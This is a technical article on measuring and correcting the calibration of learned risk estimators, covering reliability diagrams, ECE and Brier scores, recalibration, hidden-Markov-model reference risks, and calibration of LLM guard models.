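# Checking the calibration of learned risk estimators in autonomous and AI systems

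## What a risk estimator reports and what it means for it to be calibrated

A learned risk estimator is a trained function that runs alongside a robot, a vehicle or a language model and uses the observations recorded so far to estimate the probability that a stated failure will happen within a stated time. Engineers use that estimate to decide when the system should warn, stop or hand over to a person, usually by setting an alarm threshold above which it takes one of those actions. The numerical value therefore matters as well as the ranking of one situation against another. An estimator is calibrated if its probabilities match how often failures happen. If situations with an estimate of 0.1 end in failure three times out of ten, the estimator is not calibrated, and a threshold of 0.2 will let all of them pass without an alarm.

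*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an autonomous aircraft approaching a runway while vehicles move on the ground. The *state* is the true situation, including the positions of the plane and the vehicles. An *observation* is a noisy report of that state from the plane's cameras and perception software, and the estimator receives a sequence of these observations. *Failure* means violating a written safety specification, which here requires the plane and ground traffic to stay a minimum distance apart at all times. The *horizon* is the number of time steps within which a violation counts, which is 25 or 35 in the airport benchmarks. *Risk* is the probability that the system violates the specification within the horizon, starting from a given point in the run. This definition leaves out the severity of the harm,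 although engineers often multiply the probability by it.

The failure event needs exact wording, because a probability that is right for one event can be wrong for another. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) studies camera-driven racing cars, and its training label records whether the car is safe exactly k steps ahead. That is different from staying on the track for all k steps, since a car can leave the track and come back. The paper's predictors also output the chance of safety, so the risk is 1 minus their output.

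### The hidden state and the ideal estimator

Anyone who knew the system's state and had a correct model of how it evolves could calculate the risk. But the estimator has only observations, and several states can produce the same ones. A single camera frame of a racing car gives its position on the track but not its speed, which is one reason Mao and colleagues feed their predictors a window of recent frames. Even a window does not always determine the state. Every estimate therefore involves uncertainty about both the system's current state and what it will do next.

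Junges, Torfah and Seshia (2021), in *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes*, worked the runway case through on a toy model. The vehicle occupies one of three positions, R, M or L, and M is the dangerous one when the plane reaches the runway. It starts at R. In the next step it stays there or moves to M, with probability 1/2 each. The perception software now reports M. It does so with probability 3/4 when the vehicle really is at M, and by mistake with probability 1/3 when the vehicle is still at R. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the vehicle is at M:

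(1/2 × 3/4) / (1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 1/3) = 9/13

The remaining 4/13 belongs to R. To get from there to a risk, Junges and colleagues multiply the risk of each state by the probability of that state given the observations, and add up the products:

risk given the observations = Σ P(state | observations) × risk(state)

Suppose the probability of a violation within the horizon is 0.02 from R and 0.15 from M. The risk given these two readings is then 4/13 × 0.02 + 9/13 × 0.15 = 0.11.

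Skurka and colleagues define their "ideal monitor" as the function of the observations with the smallest loss. When the loss is mean squared error, the ideal monitor outputs this weighted average for every sequence of observations. For a fixed sequence, the mean squared difference between a reported number m and the risk of the actual state equals (m − average)² plus the variance of the risk among the states that fit the observations. The variance does not depend on m, so the error is smallest when m equals the average.

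The ideal estimate of 0.11 does not match the true risk of any individual landing in the example, which is either 0.02 or 0.15 depending on the actual state. Only more information, not training, can correct this error. In the toy model, a further reading of L lowers the probability that the vehicle is at M to about 0.0001, and the ideal estimate changes accordingly. A plane with a better camera would have a different ideal estimator.

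### Calibration and discrimination

Imagine 13,000 landings that all produce the readings R and then M. On the illustrative numbers the vehicle is at R in about 4,000 of them, of which 80 end in a violation, and at M in about 9,000, of which 1,350 do. That makes 1,430 violations, or 11%. The estimate of 0.11 is right as a statement about the group. Calibration demands this kind of agreement for every value p that the estimator reports:

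P(failure | estimate = p) = p

Sun, Song and Hero (2023), in *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers*, point out that calibration is a weaker requirement than matching the probability of failure given everything observed. An estimator that matches this probability is always calibrated, but calibration groups cases only by the reported number. Many different sequences of observations can lead to the same number, and if the estimate is too high for some of them and too low for others, the errors can cancel. A calibrated estimator can therefore be far from the probability of failure for a particular sequence.

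A function that ignores its inputs can still be perfectly calibrated. If 5% of all landings end in a violation, a function that reports 0.05 every time meets the definition, because 5% of the cases given 0.05 fail. But it is useless for telling landings apart, since any alarm threshold would trigger on all of them or on none. Höltgen (2026) points out in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that calibration fixes how many events will occur but not which ones. *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?* (2026) tested forecasts for Italian football matches and found that the constant base-rate forecast was nearly perfectly calibrated but had almost no power to separate one result from another.

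The constant function lacks discrimination, the degree to which estimates separate the cases that fail from those that do not, regardless of their numerical values. An estimator can discriminate well without being calibrated. For example, one that reported 0.02 before every violation and 0.01 before every safe landing would discriminate perfectly, but its numbers would be badly wrong. Poor calibration is easier to correct than poor discrimination, because a developer can use recorded outcomes to map 0.02 to 1 and 0.01 to 0. Remapping cannot make the constant function discriminate, because it reports the same value for every case.

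Researchers disagree about how much calibration is worth by itself. Höltgen quotes Perdomo and Recht (2025), who hold that calibration helps communication by giving people a shared reading of the numbers, but means little beyond that. He replies that it also matters when decisions are made by threshold. Suppose carrying an umbrella on a dry day has a loss of 1 and getting caught in the rain without one has a loss of 3. Taking the umbrella then has the lower expected loss whenever the forecast exceeds 0.25. If the forecasts are calibrated at each value they take, that threshold also gives the lowest actual total loss among all threshold rules. Alarm thresholds work the same way. If a missed violation is 99 times as bad as a needless go-around, the threshold should be 0.01, and this choice is sound only if an estimate of 0.01 corresponds to one failure in a hundred. Höltgen's position seems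 the stronger one for risk estimators, but it assumes that someone has quantified the losses, and a calibrated estimator with poor discrimination will still lead to poor decisions.

### Measuring the gap

A trained estimator rarely outputs the same number twice, so checking its calibration on data requires grouping similar estimates into bins. A *reliability diagram* plots one point for each bin, with the mean estimate on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency of failure on the vertical axis. Calibrated estimates lie on the diagonal, apart from chance variation, which can be large when bins hold few failures. A point above the diagonal means that the estimator understates the risk in that bin. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) describes the diagram for classifiers, where it plots accuracy against the network's confidence in its own answer.

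The *expected calibration error* (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number: the average distance between mean estimate and observed frequency, with each bin weighted by its share of the cases. The *Brier score* does without bins and averages the squared difference between each estimate and its outcome, recorded as 1 for failure and 0 otherwise. Take 200 episodes, half with an estimate of 0.1 and half with 0.4:

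| Estimate | Episodes | Failures | Observed frequency | Gap | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 5 × 0.9² + 95 × 0.1² = 5 |
| 0.4 | 100 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 50 × 0.6² + 50 × 0.4² = 26 |

ECE = (100/200) × 0.05 + (100/200) × 0.10 = 0.075

Brier score = (5 + 26) / 200 = 0.155

The estimator overstates the risk of the episodes at 0.1 and understates the risk of those at 0.4, which fail half the time. Understatement is the dangerous error because, with an alarm threshold of 0.45, none of those 50 failures would have triggered an alarm. The ECE doesn't show whether risk is overstated or understated because it uses absolute distances. If 15 episodes had failed at 0.1 and 30 at 0.4, both errors would be reversed but the ECE would still be 0.075. Comparing only the totals would show even less, since the estimates add up to 50 expected failures against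 55 actual ones, which looks like a small error. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also give a maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.10 here.

The Brier score mixes calibration with discrimination. Sun and colleagues split the mean squared error into three parts: the variance of the outcomes, minus the *sharpness* (how far the observed frequencies at the different estimates spread around the overall failure rate), plus the miscalibration. In the example the overall failure rate is 55/200, or 0.275, and the parts are

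0.199375 − 0.050625 + 0.006250 = 0.155

Most of the Brier score comes from uncertainty about the outcomes that remains given the estimates, and very little comes from miscalibration. A function that reported 0.275 for all 200 episodes would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of about 0.199. This uninformative function would rank first by ECE and second by Brier score. A lower Brier score does not always indicate better calibration, although Mao and colleagues write that a lower value of either measure does. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019) raises the same objection to scores of this type, noting that a calibrated model can have a poor score.

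*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) counts 82 major measures. Knowing the type of network is no substitute for measuring its calibration. Guo and colleagues found that the deep image classifiers of 2017 were markedly overconfident, while *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found newer families that were both accurate and well calibrated.

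### Outcomes and reference risks

All of these measures compare estimates with outcomes, but a single outcome is very weak evidence about whether a single estimate is accurate. If a landing with an estimated risk of 0.11 ends safely, the true risk could still have been 0.01 or 0.5. Even an ideal estimate of 0.11 differs from the outcome, by 0.11 if the landing is safe (0) and by 0.89 if it is not (1). Testing the estimator therefore requires comparing its estimates with how often unsafe outcomes occur over a group of cases.

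The alternative is to compare the estimate with another probability. A *reference model* is a formal model or simulator of the system from which engineers can compute risk independently of the estimator, and the *reference risk* is the probability of failure it gives for a particular situation. For example, if the toy runway model gives 0.11 for a sequence of readings and a trained estimator outputs 0.04, the estimator understates the risk by 0.07 according to the model. Engineers can calculate this without observing a landing. Skurka and colleagues score their learned monitors this way, using the average distance between the monitor's output and the ideal output over sampled sequences of observations. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (2025) applies the idea to alarms. Its reference is a hidden Markov model, in which a system moves at random between unseen states that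 produce observations, and the check is whether any sequence with a risk above the threshold fails to raise an alarm. The prototype produced monitors that are provably correct on 10²² sequences, far more than any set of recorded episodes could cover.

Comparing an estimate with a reference risk is fair only if both are based on the same information. A simulator has the full state, while the estimator may have only camera readings. If the simulated vehicle is at M, the risk given the full state is 0.15, but 0.11 is still the best possible estimate from the camera readings. Engineers can obtain reference risks by exact calculation or repeated simulation, and in both cases they have to decide whether to compute the risk given the full state or the risk given the estimator's inputs.

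There are three main ways to check an estimator. The first is to test it against outcomes from held-out episodes, which were not used to train it or adjust its outputs. This assumes that those episodes resemble the ones met in operation and include enough failures to reveal an error. The second is to compare its estimates with reference risks, which avoids waiting for failures but assumes that the reference model describes the real system. The third is to require only conservative estimates or bounded error rates rather than exact probabilities. This still assumes either that the real system lies within the range of models considered or that new episodes behave statistically like those used to set the bound.

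## Testing estimates against held-out outcomes

The most direct way to check a risk estimator is to run the system, record the risk estimates and the outcomes, and compare the two. This doesn't require a model of the system, because the record already includes any failures caused by, for example, a camera that works badly in low sun or steering software that behaves oddly in tight bends. With enough independent episodes, the observed frequency of failure at each estimate approaches the true frequency, however the system works inside.

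Testing against recorded outcomes matters most for controllers that turn camera images directly into commands. Mao, Sobolewski and Ruchkin (2023) explain in *How Safe Am I Given What I See?* that engineers who model such a system formally have to model the camera as well as the vehicle. They can work out the geometry behind the pixel values, which is laborious and fits only one system, or use a simplified approximation that may be inaccurate. Testing against recorded outcomes avoids both problems. The same check works for large robot policies that turn images and written instructions into movements. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) defines their calibration by task success alone.

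### Three sets of episodes

The data come in episodes, such as one landing, one lap or one attempt at a task. For each time step, engineers store the observations available so far and the outcome. They have to keep recording for the full prediction horizon after the last step they use. Otherwise they would count a run as safe if the recording stopped three seconds before a crash.

They then divide the episodes into three sets. They fit the estimator on the training set, correct its outputs on the calibration set, and measure the result on the test set. As is usual, *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) learns the correction from the calibration set and applies it to the test set without further adjustment, even to the bin boundaries.

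All the steps of an episode have to go into the same set. Suppose a car drives 100 laps of 500 steps each and leaves the track in 10 of them. With a horizon of 25 steps, each of those 10 laps contributes 25 steps with an outcome of 1. Neighbouring steps have almost the same images and nearly always the same outcome. If an engineer assigns individual steps to the three sets at random, steps from nearly every crash will end up in all three. The network can then give step 201 of a crash a high risk in the test because it trained on step 200 of the same crash, so a good result would show only that it had memorised those laps.

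Splitting by lap prevents this and also shows how little evidence there is. The record contains 250 steps with an outcome of 1 but only ten crashes, perhaps two of them in the test set. The number of crashes needed depends on the size of the error the engineers want to detect.

### Correcting the estimates

*Recalibration* replaces each estimate p with a corrected one, using a function learned from the calibration set. *Local Calibration* (2021) lists four standard methods. Two transform the log-odds of the estimate, z = ln(p / (1 − p)), then convert the result back into a probability with the logistic function σ.

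- Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a single number T, so the new estimate is σ(z/T). With T = 2, an estimate of 0.02 becomes 0.125 and one of 0.98 becomes 0.875.
- Platt scaling fits two numbers, A and B, and reports σ(Az + B). It can therefore shift all the estimates up or down as well as stretch or compress them.
- Histogram binning groups similar estimates and replaces each one with the observed frequency of failure in its bin.
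- Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. If cases near 0.1 fail 3 times in 20 and cases near 0.2 fail once in 20, it merges the two groups and gives both a risk of 4/40, or 0.1.

Temperature scaling is popular for classifiers because it never changes which answer is most probable, so accuracy stays the same, as *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) points out. This is a weakness for rare failures, because an estimate of 0.5 has log-odds of zero, which stay zero when divided by any temperature T. If an estimator outputs 0.5 in situations that fail 5% of the time, temperature scaling leaves the estimate at 0.5, while Platt scaling with A = 1 and B = −2.94 corrects it to about 0.05.

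More flexible methods need more data. Isotonic regression can correct any distortion that preserves the order of the estimates, but *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* warns that it overfits more easily. Histogram binning has a similar problem when bins contain few cases. If a bin holds 20 independent episodes with a true failure rate of 0.1, there is a 12% chance that none of them fails, and the method will report a risk of zero for every later case in that bin. *CalArena* (2026), a large benchmark of recalibration methods, includes many newer alternatives, some based on decision trees, but describes isotonic regression as arguably the most widely used method that does not assume a particular formula.

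Histogram binning also shows why the calibration set cannot be reused as the test set. Each corrected estimate equals the observed frequency in its bin on the episodes used for fitting. The ECE over those bins is therefore exactly zero on those episodes, even if every corrected estimate is badly wrong for future ones.

### Safety chances from camera images

Mao, Sobolewski and Ruchkin applied this procedure to image-controlled systems. Like those in the 2025 racing-car study, which extended this work, their predictors output a *safety chance* for k steps ahead rather than a risk. According to their paper, earlier work offered guarantees on such predictions only for systems with a low-dimensional model.

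The 2023 study used two simulated systems. A racing car counts as safe while it is on the track, and a cart balancing a pole counts as safe while the pole is within 6 degrees of upright. Mao and colleagues chose simulators because they needed a large number of violations, which real driving data rarely contain, and because a simulator gives the car's true position. The best argument for the method is that it needs no model of the system, but that argument is somewhat weaker here because the failures came from a simulator.

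The researchers compared two kinds of predictor. The first is a single network that takes recent images and directly outputs the chance of safety. The second, a forecast-then-judge predictor, generates the image that the camera is expected to record k steps later, and a separate component, the judge, then classifies that image as safe or unsafe. The forecast images are often distorted, sometimes with inverted colours, so the researchers had to build judges that could handle distortion. One checks the brightness of the pixels around the car, and another is a network trained on deliberately altered images.

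Forecasting deteriorated faster than the single networks as the horizon grew, although Mao and colleagues had expected it to do better at long horizons because it involves learning how the system moves. On the racing car, the F1 score (a measure of classification quality, here out of 100) fell from 96.7 at 20 steps to 72.3 at 200 steps for one of the single networks, and from 93.5 to 60.2 for one of the forecast-then-judge predictors. They attribute this to the difficulty of learning coherent long-term dynamics. For these two systems, at least, explicit forecasting did not help estimate risk.

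Before correction, the predictors' safety chances were typically too extreme. Chances above 0.5 were too high and chances below 0.5 were too low. In terms of risk, the predictors understated the danger in the situations that they rated as safe, which is where an alarm would fail to sound. The researchers tried seven recalibration methods on the calibration set and kept the one with the lowest ECE. Isotonic regression worked best for the car, and a variant of it worked best for the pole. These are some of the results on the test set, all for predictors trained on data from one particular controller:

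| Predictor and system | Steps ahead | ECE before | ECE after | Brier before | Brier after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network (recurrent), car | 20 | 0.025 | 0.003 | 0.033 | 0.029 |
| Single network (recurrent), car | 200 | 0.251 | 0.018 | 0.269 | 0.195 |
| Single network (convolutional), pole | 3 | 0.492 | 0.001 | 0.484 | 0.003 |
| Forecast-then-judge, pole | 27 | 0.220 | 0.012 | 0.226 | 0.125 |
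| Forecast-then-judge, car | 200 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.440 | 0.427 |

Recalibration cut the Brier score of the convolutional network for the pole from 0.484 to 0.003, which is possible only if the network's raw outputs already separated safe cases from unsafe ones almost perfectly. Those outputs were probably bunched at one end of the scale, so remapping them was enough. For the recurrent network for the car at 200 steps, recalibration cut the ECE by more than 90%. The corrected estimates are well calibrated, but they separate safe cases from unsafe ones only weakly. Their Brier score of 0.195 is not far below the 0.25 that a constant estimate of 0.5 would get when half the cases are unsafe.

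The forecast-then-judge predictor's scores on the car, a Brier score of 0.427 and an ECE of 0.001, are inconsistent. A yes-or-no outcome has a variance of at most 0.25, so an estimator with almost no calibration error cannot have a Brier score far above 0.25. This suggests that one of the two scores is wrong, and the low ECE values for this group deserve little weight.

Two of the study's data-handling choices also limit what its ECE values mean. Mao and colleagues describe a random partition of the samples and do not mention keeping episodes together, so near-identical images from the same run may have ended up in different sets. They also resampled the training and test data until half the cases were safe and half unsafe, so the ECE values measure calibration at an artificial failure rate. Suppose an estimator is perfectly calibrated on the balanced data, but only 5% of cases in operation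 are unsafe and each class otherwise looks the same. The true odds of failure are then 1/19 of the estimated odds. An estimate of 0.5 corresponds to a true risk of 0.05, and an estimate of 0.2 to about 0.013. Platt scaling with A = 1 and B = −2.94 would correct this, but only if the engineers know the real failure rate.

### Collision estimates for candidate actions

The racing-car predictors estimate what will happen under the current controller, but a robot choosing between several movements needs a separate estimate for each one. Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, built a system that produces these estimates. A policy proposes 16 short action sequences, and a learned predictor estimates how the scene would develop over the next two seconds under each, including the probability of a collision. The system ranks the candidates by these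 estimates and other scores, while a separate set of fixed rules vetoes any action that breaks a physical limit. The researchers tested the estimates only on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of manipulation tasks, and have not yet carried out their planned comparison across different kinds of robot.

Zhong and colleagues labeled collisions using contact events in the simulator. To collect enough collisions, they included runs by a deliberately under-trained policy, which made about 12% of the examples positive. The failure rate therefore partly reflects how the researchers built the dataset, as it did with the balanced data for the racing car.

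The published detailed calibration results cover one training run (random seed 0) with 1,000 examples. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE from 0.072 to 0.052 and the Brier score from 0.093 to 0.079. Collisions made up 11.4% of the examples, so a constant estimate of 0.114 would have had a worse Brier score of 0.101. But the remaining average gap of 0.052 between estimated and observed risk is nearly half the collision rate, although some of it is chance because the sample has only 114 collisions spread over 15 bins.

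The paper's main improvement is larger and comes from a different comparison. Averaged over three seeds, ECE was 0.14 for models trained without a miscalibration penalty and 0.04 for models trained with one. Discrimination hardly changed. The probability that a randomly chosen collision received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen safe case was 0.87 without the penalty and 0.88 with it. This is good evidence that developers can improve calibration without improving the ranking.

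### What happens when the test data set the threshold

Zhong and colleagues also report a *miss rate*, the share of collisions whose estimate falls below the alarm threshold. It was 0.097 for the run with 1,000 examples. They disclose that they chose the threshold on the same examples they used to measure the miss rate, because the results file had no separate validation set.

The threshold was set to catch at least 90% of the 114 collisions in the sample, so it could miss 11 but not 12. This guaranteed a miss rate just under 0.10, however good or bad the estimator was. Random scores would have produced the same miss rate, but with alarms in about 90% of safe cases. The reported rate of 0.097 confirms that the threshold was set as intended, but it doesn't measure how many collisions the system would miss on new data.

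If the examples are independent, a threshold placed at the 12th-lowest estimate among 114 collisions will miss, on average, 12/115 of new collisions, or about 10.4%. The true miss rate for any one threshold chosen this way could easily be anywhere from 6% to 17%, and measuring it on the sample used to choose the threshold doesn't show this range.

Choosing the threshold that performs best on a sample tends to overstate its accuracy, because each candidate's measured performance is partly luck. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* measured this effect by drawing many samples from a large database and selecting the best cut-off score in each. Compared with a cut-off of 8 in the full database, sensitivity (the share of true cases detected) was overestimated by an average of 6.4 percentage points in samples of 100 people, 2.2 points in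 samples of 500 and 1.8 points in samples of 1,000. Larger samples reduce this bias, and evaluating the chosen threshold on a separate test set removes it.

Zhong and colleagues describe a protocol with separate validation and test sets for their main table, which gives a miss rate of 0.14 for the full system. They say that they set every method's threshold to catch 90% of collisions on validation data, so every method should miss roughly 10% on similar test data. The table's miss rates of 0.52 for a rule-based detector and 0.88 for random guessing are therefore hard to explain. They attribute the spread to the use of separate sets, but ordinary differences between two samples could not raise a miss rate from 0.10 to 0.88. Random guessing would have that miss rate if it raised alarms in only 12% of cases. The methods were probably not compared at equally cautious thresholds. The claimed fall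 in the miss rate from 0.21 to 0.14 "at matched recall" is also doubtful, because recall is the share of collisions caught, and methods with equal recall have equal miss rates.

### Guard models and human labels

Developers of language models use the same measures for *guard models*, which read a user's prompt or a chatbot's reply and estimate the probability that it is unsafe. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 of them on seven benchmarks not used to train the paper's own model, LLaDA-Guard. Most guard models predict the word "safe" or "unsafe" after reading the text. LLaDA-Guard instead hides parts of the text and calculates how well it can fill them in under each label. The difference between the two scores gives the probability.

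| Guard model | Average ECE | Lowest on any benchmark | Highest on any benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.0875 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.0951 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.1091 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 0.1181 | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.1190 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 0.1263 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.1274 | 0.03 | 0.27 |
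| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.1384 | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 0.1421 | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 0.1605 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 0.1661 | 0.03 | 0.34 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.1979 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 2B | 0.2577 | 0.03 | 0.65 |

The researchers' own model has the lowest average, but it comes first on only one of the seven benchmarks. The differences within each row are mostly larger than the differences between the averages. Llama Guard 3, for example, has an ECE of 0.02 on one set of chatbot replies and 0.27 on another. The average therefore depends heavily on which benchmarks it includes. One of them, PHTest, consists entirely of harmless prompts that look suspicious, such as one asking how to kill a mosquito. Granite Guardian's smallest model classified only 28% of them correctly, which explains its ECE of 0.65 there.

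Lek and colleagues ran the competing models with their recommended settings and describe no recalibration step. The table therefore compares the models as released and does not show how much of the gap a developer could close with temperature or Platt scaling on a few hundred labelled texts. Some of the competitors were also trained on unpublished data, so outsiders cannot confirm that every benchmark was held out from their training data.

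The ECE in this table also differs from the one used for risk because Lek and colleagues group the estimates by the model's confidence in its answer, whether "safe" or "unsafe". Unsafe probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 both count as 90% confidence. Suppose a guard model gives 0.1 to 100 texts, of which 15 are unsafe, and 0.9 to another 100, of which 95 are unsafe. It understates the risk by 0.05 in both groups. But its answers are right for 85 texts in the first group and 95 in the second, or 90% overall, which matches its confidence, so the ECE is zero. Anyone choosing an alarm threshold should group the texts by the unsafe probability itself.

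The deeper difference from the robot studies is that a guard model's outcomes are judgements about texts under a particular policy, whereas a simulated collision is an event that the simulator records. Lek and colleagues converted every label such as harmful, toxic or policy-violating to "unsafe". Suppose a guard model gives 0.3 to 100 texts and annotators mark 30 of them as unsafe, so the estimates are perfectly calibrated. If other annotators with a stricter policy mark 45 of the same texts, the gap between the estimated and observed rates becomes 0.15. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that their model inherits the label noise and policy assumptions of its training data.

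Robot data can have a milder form of this problem. On real robots, Zhong and colleagues would infer collisions from sudden changes in force and from tracking errors, and these inferences can be wrong. But the label is meant to record a physical contact, so a better sensor could settle a disputed case. A disputed label on a text can only be checked against another judgement.

Annotators would label unsafe about 30% of the texts that a calibrated guard model scores at 0.3. The score is useful for enforcing a content policy, because the policy is about exactly these judgements. But it is not the probability that a text leads to harm, and it specifies no period in which harm would have to occur. To test a probability of harm, researchers would need to find out what people did after reading the replies, which benchmarks of labelled texts do not record.

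## Comparing estimates with probabilities computed from a formal model

Recorded outcomes reveal an error only where failures have happened often enough to count. Suppose a particular sequence of readings occurs in one landing in 100,000, its true risk is 0.1, and the estimator outputs 0.01. Fifty such landings would probably expose the error, because about five would end in failure, while the estimates imply an average of 0.5. But collecting them would take about five million landings, and pooling them with all the other landings that received an estimate of 0.01 would hide the error in the average. An engineer with a correct model of the plane, the ground traffic and the camera can calculate the true risk directly and see that the estimate is 0.09 too low.

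The same calculation works for any sequence of readings and gives the size and direction of each error. It depends on the model, and *Alignment Monitoring* (2025) stresses that engineers must separately ensure that a probabilistic model is an accurate abstraction of the deployed system.

### Hidden Markov models

The usual formal model for this purpose is a hidden Markov model. It has a finite set of states and three sets of probabilities: the chance of starting in each state, the chance of moving from each state to each other state in one time step, and the chance that each state produces each observation. The next state depends only on the current one, so the state has to include anything about the past that affects the future, such as a vehicle's speed.

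The risk of each state follows from the transition probabilities by working backwards from the horizon. With zero steps left, the risk is 1 for a state that violates the specification and 0 for any other. With h steps left, a violating state still has a risk of 1, and the risk of any other state s is

risk(s, h) = Σ P(s → s′) × risk(s′, h − 1)

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. No failure has to occur for this to work, and a risk of one in a billion takes no more steps to compute than a risk of one half.

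*Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* illustrates the idea with a car that is on a dry road, on an icy patch or off the road altogether. Its sensor recognises a dry road but reports "icy" in both of the other states. The transition probabilities below reproduce the risks that the paper gives for two sequences of readings:

| Current state | Next: dry | Next: icy | Next: off the road |
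|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0 | 9/10 | 1/10 |
| Icy | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Off the road | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The paper assigns a risk of 1 to being off the road and 0 to the other two states, so the risk of a sequence of readings is the probability that the car has already left the road.

### Filtering

*Filtering* keeps a probability for every state and updates all of them after each observation. It first uses the transition probabilities to predict the next state, then multiplies each prediction by the chance that the state would produce the new observation, and finally rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

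new P(s′) ∝ P(observation | s′) × Σ P(s) × P(s → s′)

Suppose the car's sensor reports dry, icy, icy. After the first reading the car is certainly on a dry road. One step later it is on ice with probability 9/10 and off the road with probability 1/10, and the second reading fits both states equally well, so those probabilities stand. The next prediction is

- dry: 9/10 × 1/2 = 18/40
- icy: 9/10 × 1/4 = 9/40
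- off the road: 9/10 × 1/4 + 1/10 × 1 = 13/40

The third reading rules out a dry road. The other two probabilities add up to 22/40, and dividing each by that total gives 9/22 for ice and 13/22 for off the road, so the reference risk is 13/22, or 0.59. If the risk also covered the next step, a car on ice would have a risk of 1/4 and a car off the road a risk of 1, so the reference risk would be 9/22 × 1/4 + 13/22 = 0.69.

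A monitor can misjudge the risk if it doesn't keep the whole distribution over hidden states. Skurka and colleagues criticise earlier monitors that select only the most likely state. In this example, such a monitor would estimate the risk as 0 after one icy reading, when it is 0.1, and as 1 after two, when it is 0.59.

Now suppose a developer trains an estimator that uses only the latest reading, on data from the second and third time steps of many runs. The second reading is always icy and the third is icy in 11/20 of runs, so the share of icy readings at which the car is off the road is

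(1 × 1/10 + 11/20 × 13/22) / (1 + 11/20) = 0.27

A well-trained estimator will output 0.27 for every icy reading and be perfectly calibrated on those time steps, so a reliability diagram would show no fault. Comparing its output with the reference risk shows that it overstates the risk by 0.17 after one icy reading and understates it by 0.32 after two. With an alarm threshold of 0.3, it would never raise an alarm, even when the car has more likely than not left the road.

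The comparison also points to the remedy, which is to give the estimator earlier readings as well.

### Unrolling

Junges, Torfah and Seshia's 2021 paper also computes the risk by *unrolling*, which turns the problem into finding the probability of reaching a target state. A *model checker*, a program that calculates such probabilities in a formal model, can then solve it. The method makes a separate copy of the model's states for every time step in the sequence and adds two end states, one for failure and one for safety. Each state in the last copy leads to the failure state with a probability equal to its risk and otherwise to the safe state. The method then sends every run that disagrees with the recorded observations back to the start. The probability of eventually reaching the failure state is the risk given those observations.

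In the driving example, a run reaches failure with probability 13/40, reaches safety with probability 9/40 and contradicts the third reading with probability 18/40. If x is the probability of eventually reaching failure, then

x = 13/40 + 18/40 × x

and x is 13/22, as before. Filtering is the simpler method here, since it needs only one update per reading, whereas the unrolled model grows with the length of the sequence.

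### When the model leaves choices open

Unrolling becomes useful when engineers do not know all the probabilities. For example, they may know that a ground vehicle can wait or cross the runway, but not how often it does either. A *Markov decision process* can represent this. It lists the possible actions in each state and the probabilities of each action's outcomes, but does not assign probabilities to the actions themselves. A rule for choosing actions, called a scheduler, turns the process into an ordinary probabilistic model.

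The risk then depends on the scheduler. In the toy runway model, the scheduler determines whether the plane moves closer and whether the vehicle has an order to wait. The earlier probability of 0.0001 that the vehicle is at M after the readings R, M and L was computed for a plane that moves closer at every step. If the plane instead moves closer in the first step but holds its distance in the second when the vehicle is still at R, the same readings give a probability of nearly 0.03 that the vehicle is at M, although in almost all of those cases the plane is still further from the runway. Junges and colleagues define the risk as the highest value that any scheduler can produce.

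Filtering now has to track a set of distributions, because each choice leads to a different one. Junges and colleagues reduce the set by keeping only its corners, since the highest risk always occurs at one of them. But they construct models with 2n + 1 states for which the set has 2ⁿ corners, so a model with 41 states can require more than a million distributions. Dropping the corners that currently have a low risk is unsafe, because later observations can make any of them the riskiest. Rounding small probabilities down to zero is also unsafe, because it can make a sequence that really occurs look impossible, and there is no upper limit on the resulting error. Unrolling avoids this exponential growth because the model checker can find the worst choices by solving a linear program, in time polynomial in the size of the model and the length of the sequence.

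The practical difference was less clear-cut than the theory suggests. Junges and colleagues generated 50 random sequences for each benchmark and allowed one second to compute the risk after each reading. These are the numbers of sequences for which each method kept up for 500 readings, using an exact model checker for unrolling:

| Benchmark | States | Filtering | Unrolling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runway, simple sensor | 20,910 | 50 | 50 |
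| Runway, two-state sensor | 20,232 | 0 | 50 |
| Runway, two-state sensor, larger version | 41,820 | 0 | 11 |
| Robot with a draining battery, two-state sensor | 90,145 | 50 | 46 |
| Robot avoiding another with a hidden intention | 377,101 | 50 | 45 |
| Robot avoiding another with a limited view | 2,161 | 1 | 49 |

Filtering handled the model with 377,101 states but almost always failed on the one with 2,161. It slows down when many states fit the same observations and the open choices strongly affect the probabilities of those states. A faster, approximate model checker completed all 50 sequences on the larger runway model but only 35 on the smallest robot model, because unlikely sequences are numerically difficult for it.

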